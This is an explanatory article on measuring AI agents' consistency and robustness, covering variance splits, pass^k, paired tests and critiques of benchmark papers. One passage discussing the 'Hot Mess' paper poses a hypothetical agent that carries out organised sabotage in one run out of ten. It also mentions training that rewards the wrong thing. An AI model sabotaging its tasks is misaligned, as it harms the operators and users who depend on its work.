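If a new task costs 25 times as much as a run, the best number of runs per task is five for an agent like DeepSWE-preview, whose variance is split equally between tasks and repeated runs. For the models in the programming study, it is two or three. Precision changes little near the best number, so an approximate answer is good enough. Zhou and colleagues recommend running a pilot with two or three runs per task to estimate both variances, then spending the rest of the budget on new tasks.

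The variance of the observed success rates tends to overstate the true variance between tasks, because chance spreads out the observed rates even when the true probabilities are equal. With five runs per task, Agent B's observed rates would have a variance of about 0.032, although its true variance between tasks is zero. To correct for this, the evaluator subtracts the estimated within-task variance divided by R. To estimate the within-task variance, the evaluator averages p̂(1 − p̂) over the tasks, where p̂ is the observed success rate on a task, and multiplies by R/(R − 1).

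### Comparing two agents

Comparing agents often takes far more runs than checking whether one agent works at all. A common approximation for the number of runs per agent is 16 × (standard deviation / difference)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the 5% significance level. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the median standard deviation between passes was 1.5 points. Detecting a two-point difference on the same 500 tasks would therefore take about 9 passes per agent, and a one-point difference would take about 36.

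Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka reached similar numbers with the same approximation on a single task. They estimated that detecting the widest gap they saw between two agents on one model would take about 66 runs of each agent. When they compared averages of three runs, the agent with the lower overall average scored higher in 28% to 44% of the possible draws. Three runs were still enough to improve results by selection. Keeping the best of three programs that followed the rules raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as the 0.0091 average gain from switching to a larger model.

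If both agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can do better by working with the difference on each task. A hard task lowers both scores, and subtracting one from the other cancels that shared effect:

standard error of the difference = √(variance of the task-by-task differences / number of tasks)

Suppose an old agent passes 120 of 200 tasks and a new one passes 132, a difference of six points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 4.8 points, so the difference could easily be chance. But suppose the agents disagree on only 20 tasks, of which the new agent wins 16 and the old one 4. The standard error of the paired difference is then 2.2 points, and the six-point difference is 2.7 times that. For three or more agents, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which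 is equivalent to the paired test for two agents.

Pairing also makes repeated runs more valuable. More runs reduce the noise from a model giving different answers to the same question across runs, which Wang found is usually most of the noise left once differences in question difficulty cancel.

### What made computer-use agents unreliable

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) looks for the causes of inconsistency in agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The team ran each task from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks, three times under normal conditions and three times with one change, then applied two paired tests.

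For McNemar's test, a task counts as solved only if all three runs succeed. If b tasks become solved after a change and c tasks stop being solved, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. (In the example above, with one run per task, it would be (16 − 4)²/20 = 7.2.) A task that goes from one success to two doesn't affect b or c, but it does affect the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks tasks by how much their number of successes changed and compares the ranks of the improvements with those of the declines.

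The team first removed randomness from three smaller models by using temperature 0 and batch-invariant inference. The number of tasks solved in all three runs rose by 20 for OpenCUA and 19 for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell by 20 for Qwen3-VL-8B. None became fully consistent. UI-TARS-1.5 succeeded in 29.0% of its runs but solved only 20.5% of tasks in all three. Since the model now gave the same output for the same input, the remaining variation probably came from differences in what appeared on the screen.

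The other experiments used larger models. The table gives b − c, the net change in the number of tasks solved in all three runs.

| Change | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | −10 | −20 | −1 |
| Clearer instructions | +48 | +22 | +9 |
| Up to five retries, without an explanation | +41 | +20 | +50 |
| Up to five retries, with specific feedback | +68 | +34 | +100 |
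| Clearer instructions, then a plan based on earlier runs | +15 | −15 | +19 |

The last row measures the change from the agents' performance with clearer instructions. A second round of planning brought GPT-5's gain to 27 and reduced Claude's loss to 4.

Ambiguous instructions are the best-supported cause of variation between runs. An instruction may allow several reasonable results while the grader accepts only one, so an agent that interprets it differently each time will sometimes fail. Clearer instructions helped all three models. For Kimi, the net gain of nine tasks was not significant, but the increase in successes per task was significant on the Wilcoxon test.

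The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the team wrote the clearer instructions while consulting the grader's code. The simulated user who gave feedback could also see evaluation results, which a real user could not. Some of the improvement therefore reflects agents learning what the grader checks for. For GPT-5, clearer instructions raised the mean success rate by 10.5 points and the share of tasks solved in all three attempts by 12.2 points, so most of the gain looks like a general improvement. For Claude, the increases were 2.9 and 6.1 points, which suggests a larger improvement in consistency.

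Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also conclude that changes of plan between runs are a key cause of unreliability, but the evidence for this is weaker. Plans based on earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi but made Claude less reliable, and the planning process used the true results of those runs, which an operator often won't have.

### Splitting error into statistical bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much of a model's error is consistent by splitting it into statistical bias, which is the same in every run, and variance:

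error = statistical bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when every error is inconsistent.

For a pass/fail task with success probability p, the average result is 1 − p below a perfect score, so the squared statistical bias is (1 − p)². The variance is p(1 − p). Agent B has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16 on every task, so its error-incoherence is 80%. Agent A's error-incoherence is zero. For pass/fail tasks, error-incoherence is the chance that a task that failed on its last run would succeed on a fresh one.

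The study covered multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), coding tasks from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. Most measurements used at least 30 samples per question. For SWE-bench, the team applied the split to individual software tests, and for multiple-choice questions it used the probabilities the models gave to each option. For GPQA and MMLU, the worked examples in the prompt also varied from sample to sample, so the variance includes some sensitivity to changed conditions and reflects robustness as well as consistency.

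Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning and with the number of actions they took. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so the team also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar. Telling a model to reason for longer did not raise error-incoherence, and for most models it slightly reduced it. Long reasoning may therefore often be a sign that an attempt is going badly, rather than the cause.

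The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a procedure for minimizing a function. The larger of these models made smaller errors, but statistical bias fell faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose.

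Error-incoherence can rise even when an agent becomes more consistent. If the success probability on a task goes from 50% to 90%, error-incoherence also goes from 50% to 90%, while the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09. Error-incoherence rises because statistical bias falls even faster than variance.

Hägele and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from their results. They expect future AI systems to cause something like industrial accidents, and consider consistent pursuit of a goal nobody intended less likely. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the everyday meaning, and argues that no result from the experiments could have supported conclusions about future alignment.

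The arithmetic supports the objection about definitions. An agent that carried out the same well-organised sabotage in one run out of ten, and worked perfectly in the other nine, would have an error-incoherence of 90%, even though the sabotage would not be incoherent in any ordinary sense. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. They believe that none of their tasks rewarded the wrong thing to any meaningful extent, and they expect statistical bias to dominate when training does reward the wrong thing.

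The measure is still useful for deciding whether to try again. In a test with o4-mini on GPQA, averaging several answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left the statistical bias unchanged. An agent that acts in the world often can't use this method, because its first attempt may have changed a database, and the second attempt would start from the changed version.

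## Measuring consistency separately from accuracy

Some operators can check every result and rerun the agent when one is bad. They need only one success in several runs, so the useful measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. An airline whose agent gets the same request from thousands of customers needs every run to succeed. The useful measure is then pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, again averaged over tasks.

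Programmers can often use pass@k because automated tests pick out the attempt that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for customer service, where each customer normally gets one attempt. When k is 1, both metrics equal the mean success rate. For larger k they separate the two imaginary agents from earlier:

| | Agent A (always passes eight tasks, always fails two) | Agent B (80% on every task) |
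|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | 80% | over 99.99% |
| pass^8 | 80% | 17% |

Agent B's 17% is 0.8 multiplied by itself eight times. Agent A's figures are the same for every k.

### Estimating both metrics from repeated runs

Suppose an evaluator runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed. Yao and colleagues estimate both metrics by counting. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, then for one task:

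pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The evaluator then averages over tasks. If an agent passes four runs out of five on a task, there are ten ways to pick two runs, and six of them contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the observed success rate gives 0.64. Unlike the counting formulas, squaring overestimates pass^2 on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the square more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

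The difference is small for k = 2 but large for high k. On a task with a 90% success probability, the true pass^20 is 12%. Raising the success rate observed in 20 runs to the 20th power gives 26% on average.

The counting formula has a drawback too, since it gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes. When n equals k, it is the share of tasks that the agent passed every time. Passing every run does not prove perfect consistency, because an agent with a 95% chance of passing each run of a task has a 36% chance of passing all 20.

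### Adjusting pass^k for the mean

A high pass^k can come from consistency or just from a high mean success rate. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each task has a pass^8 of 66%. An agent that always passes 60% of tasks and always fails the rest has a lower pass^8, 60%, even though its results never vary.

For an agent with mean success rate m, pass^k lies between m^k and m. Raising a probability p to the power k can't increase it, so the average of p^k is at most the average of p, which is m. An agent reaches this upper limit if its success probability on every task is 0 or 1, as with Agent A. The lower limit is m^k because the curve p^k bends upwards, so for the same mean, uneven success probabilities give a higher average of p^k than equal ones. An agent reaches this limit when it has the same success probability on every task, as with Agent B.

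An evaluator can therefore ask how far pass^k has moved from its lower limit to its upper one:

adjusted index = (pass^k − m^k) / (m − m^k)

The index is 1 for Agent A and 0 for Agent B, and it would stay at those values if their means changed to anything short of 0 or 100%. It is a derivation from the two limits rather than an established benchmark metric, but for k = 2 it turns into something familiar. The average of p² is Var(p) + m², where Var(p) is the variance of the task success probabilities, so:

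(pass^2 − m²) / (m − m²) = Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

Since m(1 − m) is the total variance of pass/fail results, this is the share of the variance that lies between tasks, which is the intraclass correlation described earlier.

In the first τ-bench results, GPT-4o had a mean success rate of about 61% on the retail tasks and a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been only 2%. The adjusted index is about 0.4, so GPT-4o was much less consistent than Agent A but much more consistent than Agent B.

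The index has a serious weakness: it depends on the choice of tasks. Suppose an evaluator adds 20 trivial tasks and 20 impossible ones to Agent B's ten. B passes every run of the trivial tasks and fails every run of the impossible ones. For k = 2, its index jumps from 0 to 0.87, although B is just as unpredictable on the original ten tasks as before. A benchmark of mostly trivial and impossible tasks will make any agent look consistent.

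So the index is only worth comparing between agents that attempted the same tasks. The evaluator should also publish the counts behind it: how many tasks the agent passed every time, failed every time, and passed only some of the time.

### The Princeton formula and its correction

Rabanser and colleagues tried to remove the effect of accuracy one task at a time. For a task with K runs and an observed success rate of p̂, their preprint defined outcome consistency as:

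1 − (sample variance of the results) / (p̂(1 − p̂))

The consistency score compares the variance of the results with the largest variance possible at the same success rate. Princeton's *Methodology* also sets negative scores to 0.

The success rate of a set of pass/fail results determines their variance. The sample variance divides by K − 1 instead of K, so it is always K/(K − 1) times p̂(1 − p̂). With five runs, that ratio is 1.25 for every task with mixed results, so the formula gives −0.25, which clipping raises to 0. Dividing by K would also give a score of 0, because the ratio would be exactly 1.

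A task that an agent passed in four of five runs therefore got the same score as one it passed in two. Tasks with unanimous results scored 1, so the metric was the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. This measure is usable but depends heavily on the number of runs. Agent B would have scored about 0.33 with five runs and 0.01 with 20.

Four readers spotted the mistake, and the published version of the paper uses a different formula:

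outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

This is 1 minus the ratio of the variance to 0.25, the largest variance a pass/fail result can have. It gives 0 for a task the agent passes half the time and 1 for a task it always passes or always fails. With five runs, four successes now score 0.36 and three score 0.04.

The corrected score still rises with accuracy when the chance of success is above 50%. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.64, and one with a 95% chance scores 0.81. Below 50%, the score falls as accuracy rises, so an agent that improves from 10% to 50% on a task drops from 0.64 to 0 in consistency. No formula can avoid this dependence for a single pass/fail task, because the success probability alone determines how much the results vary. The preprint described all twelve of its metrics as independent of raw accuracy, which is too strong for this metric.

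Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. That may be right, but a small model also gets a consistency score of 1 on every hard task it always fails, which could produce the same pattern.

Consistency on GAIA also rose with task difficulty for some models and fell for others. The formula would produce this result too. As tasks get harder, a weak model's success probability might fall from 50% towards 0%, which raises its consistency score, while a strong model's might fall from 100% towards 50%, which lowers its score.

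Five runs also inflate the score. An agent with a 50% chance on a task can't split five runs evenly, so it scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. In general, the score is too high by 4p(1 − p)/K on average, which would put Agent B at 0.49 instead of 0.36. An evaluator can remove this bias from the average over tasks:

corrected average = (K × average score − 1) / (K − 1)

Without this step, an agent tested with five runs per task will tend to look more consistent than the same agent tested with 20.

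### Two models with the same mean and opposite consistency

Agents A and B are imaginary, but two current models behave much like them. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on Thinkingbox, a benchmark from Microsoft and several universities. Its 507 business tasks are set in five simulated organisations: a shop, a hotel company, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk, and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, follows a written policy, and changes records through tools.

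Each model attempted every task 20 times, for 10,140 runs per model, and each run started from a fresh copy of the database. A program then compared the whole database with the expected result and counted any missing, wrong or extra change as a failure. For 30 tasks, a language-model judge also checked the agent's last message. The table covers eight of the models.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 as reported | Tasks passed 20 times | Tasks failed 20 times | Adjusted index |
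|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 | 106 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 | 45 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 86.79% | 22.00% | 82 | 67 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 88.56% | 25.36% | 102 | 58 | 0.34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 | 147 | 0.78 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 | 31 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 38 | 54 | 0.14 |
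| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.09% | 56.21% | 15.53% | 70 | 222 | 0.43 |

The adjusted index is calculated from the number of tasks each model passed 20 times. For k = 20, m^k is almost zero, so the index is approximately the share of a model's successful runs that came from tasks it never failed.

GPT-6 Astra was fifth on pass@1 but second on pass^20. Kimi-K3's mean differed from Astra's by about one point, which is well within the error bars. But Astra had mixed results on 129 tasks, and Kimi-K3 on 408. About 78% of Astra's successes came from tasks it passed every time, compared with 23% of Kimi-K3's. Kimi-K3 solved 476 of the 507 tasks at least once, more than any other model.

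Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates the weakness of the index. Although it has the lowest mean in the table, its index value is the third highest, partly because it failed 222 tasks every time. It succeeded in about 69% of runs in the shop but only 8% at the car insurer, and the index counts that kind of contrast between tasks as consistency.

The reported pass^20 figures are also somewhat too high. Li and colleagues raised each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, because the counting formula gives zero for any task with fewer than 20 successes and so can't distinguish between weak models. They acknowledge this estimate is biased. With the counting formula, GPT-5.4 falls from 30.6% to 25.2% and Kimi-K3 from 17.6% to 13.4%, which moves Kimi-K3 from ahead of Opus 4.6 to just behind it.

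Astra falls only from 46.9% to 45.6%. Opus 5 stays at 47.53%, which is exactly 241 of 507 tasks. The model had mixed results on 160 other tasks, and any that it passed 18 or 19 times should have raised the reported figure, so the Opus 5 row probably uses the counting formula. Astra remains second either way, but its error bars overlap so much with those of Opus 5 that the order of the top two is uncertain.

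The choice between Astra and Kimi-K3 depends on what happens after a failure. To get Kimi-K3's 94%, an operator would have to recognise each failed run, undo its changes and try again, up to 20 times. Recognising failures is hard on these tasks. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs across 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent changed at least one record and ended with a normal closing message. In 67% of all the failed runs, the last tool call also returned no error. An operator who looked only at the conversation and the tool calls would have accepted most of the failed runs.

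Like Agent A, Astra suits an operator who can avoid giving it the tasks it fails. But it failed 147 tasks every time, which is a large share of the benchmark.

Some of the variation comes from the simulated user, a language model that words its messages differently in each run. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of these messages from conversations with 15 of the agents. The checkers flagged 6% as containing an unsupported or contradictory claim, but human reviewers agreed with only about half of a sample of those flags. The share of messages flagged ranged from 0.4% with one agent to 24% with GPT-5.2. An invented detail that appears in only some runs can make an agent look less consistent than it is. The check did not cover Astra or Kimi-K3, so it doesn't show whether such errors contributed to the gap between them.

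### Consistently right and consistently wrong

A score of 0 out of 20 on a task shows that an agent such as Astra fails consistently, but not whether it makes the same mistake each time. A repeated mistake often has a single cause, such as a misread rule or a wrong answer key. When the mistakes differ, the task is more likely to be too hard for the agent.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks with more than two possible answers, which makes consistency easier to measure separately from accuracy. In each of its 750 cases, an agent investigates a question about a hospital patient, using real records with the identities removed. One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to answer yes or no, or say that the record lacks the necessary data or that the case is medically ambiguous.

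For repeated runs, the benchmark defines verdict agreement as the share of cases on which every run returns the same verdict, right or wrong. It splits into two parts:

verdict agreement = pass^k + share of cases with the same wrong verdict every time

Suppose two agents each give a unanimous verdict over five runs on 75 of 100 cases. If the first is right on all 75 and the second on 55, they have the same verdict agreement, but their pass^5 scores are 75% and 55%. On the other 20 unanimous cases, the second agent gives the same wrong verdict in all five runs. A doctor who reran it on one of those cases would get that verdict again and might take it as confirmation. A majority vote over several runs would not correct the error either.

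The calculation includes only cases where every run produced a verdict the grader could read. If an agent crashes in one of five runs on a case, the calculation drops that case instead of counting it against the agent, so evaluators should report the number of dropped cases next to the agreement rate.

If the answer key is wrong on a case, an agent that answers it correctly every time will look consistently wrong. Chatrath and colleagues took their reference verdicts from three AI systems, which agreed on 556 of the 750 cases and split two to one on 183. They sent the remaining 11 to clinicians. When clinicians checked a sample, they agreed with the reference on all 46 unanimous cases but on only 18 of the 24 split ones. If that rate held for all 183 split cases, about 46 reference verdicts would be wrong, or 6% of the benchmark.

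The benchmark can also count a mistake as consistently right. Two of the three models behind the reference verdicts, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also tested on the benchmark, where they could repeat mistakes they had made as references. Cases with the same "wrong" verdict in every run are worth reading first, because each one comes from either a fault that the developer can fix or a fault in the benchmark.

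### When the path matters

Two runs can reach the same result through different sequences of actions. Rabanser and colleagues measure how similar the sequences are in two ways. The first compares how often each type of action occurs, ignoring order. The second compares order by counting the actions that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer one.

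A coding agent might search, read, edit and test in one run, and search, edit, read and test in another. Both runs contain the same actions, so they get a perfect score of 1 on the measure that ignores order. They score only 0.5 on the measure of order, because turning one sequence into the other means replacing two of the four actions. The agents in the study generally chose similar types of action each time but varied the order much more.

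Princeton compares only successful runs, since failed runs can differ for unrelated reasons. A task that an agent passes only once in five runs contributes nothing to the score, because there is no pair to compare. A weak agent's score therefore mainly reflects the tasks that are easy for it.

The order of an agent's steps matters when something could interrupt the agent or when the steps themselves have consequences. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that processes customers' purchases. If it sometimes charges the card before checking the stock, an interruption between the two steps can leave a customer paying for an item that is out of stock. An agent's work is also harder to audit or reverse when its steps vary from run to run.

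In other cases varied routes are harmless or even useful. The order in which an agent reads two files before editing them rarely matters, and an agent that knows several routes may cope better when one is blocked. For brainstorming, an operator wants the results to vary too. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving path consistency out of the overall score when flexibility is valuable, but by default it makes up a third of their consistency score. An agent can therefore lose points for harmless variation, so a reader should look at outcome consistency on its own before concluding that one agent is less dependable than another.

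The remaining third of the consistency score covers variation in time, money and tool calls, which can matter even when the route the agent takes doesn't. An agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical request is difficult to budget for. The study found large swings of this kind, especially on GAIA.

An agent can have perfect path consistency and still skip the identity check in every run. It is usually more useful to write down the few rules that matter, such as "check the stock before charging the card", and count how often the agent breaks them.

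Chatrath and colleagues do this with lists of required steps and forbidden shortcuts that clinicians wrote for each type of case. One forbidden shortcut is treating the time a doctor ordered a procedure as the time it took place. In single runs of 16 systems, between 65.3% and 76.1% of verdicts were correct. Counting only correct verdicts reached without a forbidden shortcut lowered accuracy by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and changed the systems' ranking. GPT-5.5, one of the models under test, judged whether the systems had followed the lists, so small differences in that ranking deserve some caution.

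## Changing the conditions to test robustness

An agent that passes a task 20 times out of 20 may still fail a changed version of it. To measure robustness, an evaluator changes the task and compares the agent's results with those on the original. Each change, called a perturbation, must leave the correct result the same.

| Perturbation | Example | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Cancel my subscription" becomes "end my plan" | Cancel the subscription |
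| Tool fault | A search returns a server error | Try again, or use another source |
| Changed data format | 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM | Read the same time |
| Misleading information | A tool's description wrongly rules out a type of file | Try the tool and open the file |

### Setting up a fair comparison

The perturbations should resemble problems that the agent will meet in use. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, includes only types of perturbation that represent failures in deployed systems. For example, a user's typo leads the agent to call a tool that doesn't exist, or a software library sets no time limit on requests by default, so the agent can wait forever for a reply.

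The evaluator then has to check that the correct result is still the same. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o reword their tasks, and two of their published examples show what can go wrong. One question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names Paris, which removes most of the difficulty. In the other example, which uses a stronger form of rewording than the study's main results, a passenger's "3 checked bags" become three bags "with me". An agent that takes the new wording literally could book the wrong number of checked bags and fail. The protocol discards reworded versions shorter than ten characters but describes no check that they keep the original meaning.

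*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han et al., 2026) uses a second language model to check every changed task. The model rejects a task unless only the intended part has changed, the goal is the same, at least one route still leads to the correct result, and the task still runs. The checking model can also miss a change of meaning, so a person should read a sample of the changed tasks too.

Each changed task needs to be paired with its original, using the same scaffold, budget and grader, so that the paired tests described earlier apply. If faults occur at random tool calls, an agent that makes more calls encounters more faults and so takes a harder test. *AgentRobustBench* avoids this for certain faults by injecting them at the first tool call, so every model encounters them at the same step.

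Finally, the evaluator should repeat both versions to see how much of the difference in scores is ordinary noise. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) did this with models that watch a robot and score its progress. Asking a model the same question ten times gave scores with an average standard deviation of 0.09, while rewording the instruction gave 0.52.

When evaluators want to know whether one particular change matters, such as a changed detail in a patient's notes, *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends testing a harmless rewording of similar size as a further control. In its medical tests, some effects were larger than sampling noise but no larger than the effect of the rewording, so the particular detail couldn't explain them.

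### Natural variation and deliberate attack

The average loss is a sensible summary of robustness to natural variation as long as the mix of perturbations in the test resembles the mix in use. If one phrasing in a thousand makes an agent fail, ordinary customers will rarely trigger the failure, but an attacker who finds that phrasing can trigger it every time. An average over random perturbations is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will perform under attack, and testing for attacks means searching for the perturbations that do the most damage.

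AgentPerturb falls between the two. Xu and colleagues describe their perturbations as realistic noise, but they told the model that wrote the perturbations to produce versions that a careless agent would follow and a careful one would notice. They also banned hedges such as "double-check", which might have alerted the agent. The results are therefore better evidence of how agents handle a difficult test than of how often they will fail in ordinary use.

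### Three ways to measure the loss

Suppose rewording lowers a strong agent's mean success rate from 90% to 80%, and a weak agent's from 45% to 40%.

| | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 10 | 5 |
| Ratio of new score to old | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Failure rate | 10% to 20% | 55% to 60% |
| Growth of the failure rate | 100% | 9% |

In 1,000 reworded requests, the strong agent produces 100 extra failures and the weak one 50, even though the two are equally robust when measured by the ratio. The extra failures double the work for the staff who clean up after the strong agent.

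Each measure can mislead. Points lost can make a weak agent look robust because it has few successes to lose. The ratio doesn't show how many extra failures there are. Growth in the failure rate is very sensitive when the success rate is near 100%, where a fall from 99.9% to 99.8% counts as a doubling. Publishing both scores solves the problem because readers can calculate all three measures from them.

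Rabanser and colleagues use the ratio but cap it at 1, so an agent gets no credit for doing better on the changed tasks. The cap biases the measure downward when scores are noisy. Suppose rewording has no effect on Agent B, which has an 80% chance of success on every task. With 26 tasks and five runs of each version, the reworded score will be above the original about as often as below it. The cap reduces ratios above 1 to 1 but doesn't change those below 1, so the average is about 0.98. With one run of each version, it would be about 0.95.

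Agent A, whose results never vary, would score exactly 1. The capped ratio therefore partly measures inconsistency, when it should measure only robustness. An uncapped ratio with an error bar avoids this problem, and a value clearly above 1 can be a sign that a perturbation has made the task easier, as naming Paris did.

### Worst-case scores need a worst-case control

Some evaluators report the worst result across several wordings instead of the average. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests language models on multiple-choice questions, reports the drop from the original score to the lowest score among a group of perturbations.

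Comparing the worst of several results with a single ordinary one is a common mistake that makes an agent look less robust than it is. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of passing each run of a task, and rewording the task doesn't change that. If it attempts five reworded versions once each, it passes all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Comparing that figure with 90% makes it look as if rewording lowered the pass rate by 31 percentage points. But the agent would also pass all five of five runs of the unchanged task 59% of the time, so the true loss is zero.

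The control is therefore pass^5 on the original tasks. If the agent passed all five reworded versions on 45% of tasks, rewording would account for only 14 points of the 45-point drop.

Scores for a whole benchmark have the same problem. With 100 tasks, this agent's score has a standard error of 3 points, and the lowest of five scores will average about 86.5% even if the conditions are identical. The evaluator can measure the worst condition fairly by using one set of runs to find it and a fresh set to score it.

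A fixed list of difficult wordings won't replace searching for each model's worst wording. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), models in the Llama family shared a worst wording in only 2% of cases, and Gemma models in 13%. Chance may explain part of the disagreement, since noise would also make different wordings look worst for different models.

### AgentPerturb: large losses and changing ranks

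Xu and colleagues changed one of four sources of information at a time: the user's request, the written procedure, the context carried over from earlier conversation, and the description of the tools. They changed each source in three ways, by removing something necessary, adding something irrelevant or introducing an error, which gave 12 families of perturbation.

In one task, the agent had to calculate how much value a takeover would add. The correct answer was (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about $5,872 million, where 17.1 was the buyer's own valuation multiple. The perturbation deleted 17.1 from the earlier conversation but left it in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for another figure and answered 4.5 × 466, or $2,097 million.

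The study tested ten models in the same scaffold on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon covers work across several software applications, and grades each run as pass or fail. With one perturbed version per family, each model made 300 perturbed runs on each benchmark. The table shows results for seven of the models and the average for all ten.

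| Model | APEX-Agents, original → perturbed | Relative loss | Toolathlon, original → perturbed | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
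| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4% |

All ten models did worse on the perturbed tasks of both benchmarks. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max had the same original score on APEX-Agents, but Qwen3.8-Max lost nearly three times as much. The rankings also changed between benchmarks. Kimi-K3 had the smallest relative loss on APEX-Agents but was in the middle on Toolathlon. GLM-5.2 lost a smaller share of its score than its predecessor GLM-5.1 on APEX-Agents, but a much larger share on Toolathlon.

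Scores fell by 15.3 points on APEX-Agents and 6.6 points on Toolathlon, but the relative loss was larger on Toolathlon. Xu and colleagues compare the benchmarks by relative loss because one gives partial credit and the other doesn't. Dividing by the original score doesn't fully remove that difference, so neither the absolute nor the relative comparison is reliable.

The most damaging perturbation also differed between the benchmarks. Among the five models with complete results, changes to the written procedure hurt performance most on APEX-Agents. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other change. An agent may need to ask the user for the missing information to finish such a task, so this part of the test also measures whether it asks.

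### How much of the loss is noise?

AgentPerturb does not separate the effect of a perturbation from run-to-run noise. Each model attempted each original task once, and that single run is the comparison for all 12 perturbed versions. The 300 perturbed runs reduce the noise in the perturbed results but not in the original ones. If an agent got lucky on an original task, all 12 perturbed versions of that task will seem to show a loss.

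The overall decline is still credible. If the perturbations had no effect, each model would be about as likely to gain as to lose, and the chance of 20 losses out of 20 would be about one in a million. The losses of individual models are much less certain. GLM-5.2 passed four of the 25 original Toolathlon tasks. Had it passed three, its relative loss would have been 40.8% instead of 55.6%, and had it passed five, 64.5%. (GPT-5.6 Sol's original score of 34.0% on Toolathlon would require 8.5 passes, so that figure can't come from 25 pass/fail runs.)

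Hunyuan's and Qwen's perturbed scores differ by 17.7 points over 300 runs each, a gap that run-to-run noise can't easily explain. Their original scores are equal but come from only 25 runs each. If the scores were pass/fail and half the variance lay within tasks, as the earlier estimate for DeepSWE-preview suggested, the difference between the original scores would have a standard error of nearly 10 points, so Qwen may have been the weaker agent even before the perturbations.

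In the published counts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed seven original Toolathlon tasks, then failed 20 of the 84 perturbed versions of them. The other 64 passes are 21.3% of the 300 perturbed runs, which is almost exactly its perturbed score, so it passed almost none of the perturbed versions of the 18 tasks it had originally failed. If its results varied much from run to run, it should have passed some of those by luck. Most of the 20 failures were therefore probably caused by the perturbations, though rerunning the seven original tasks a few times would have given better evidence.

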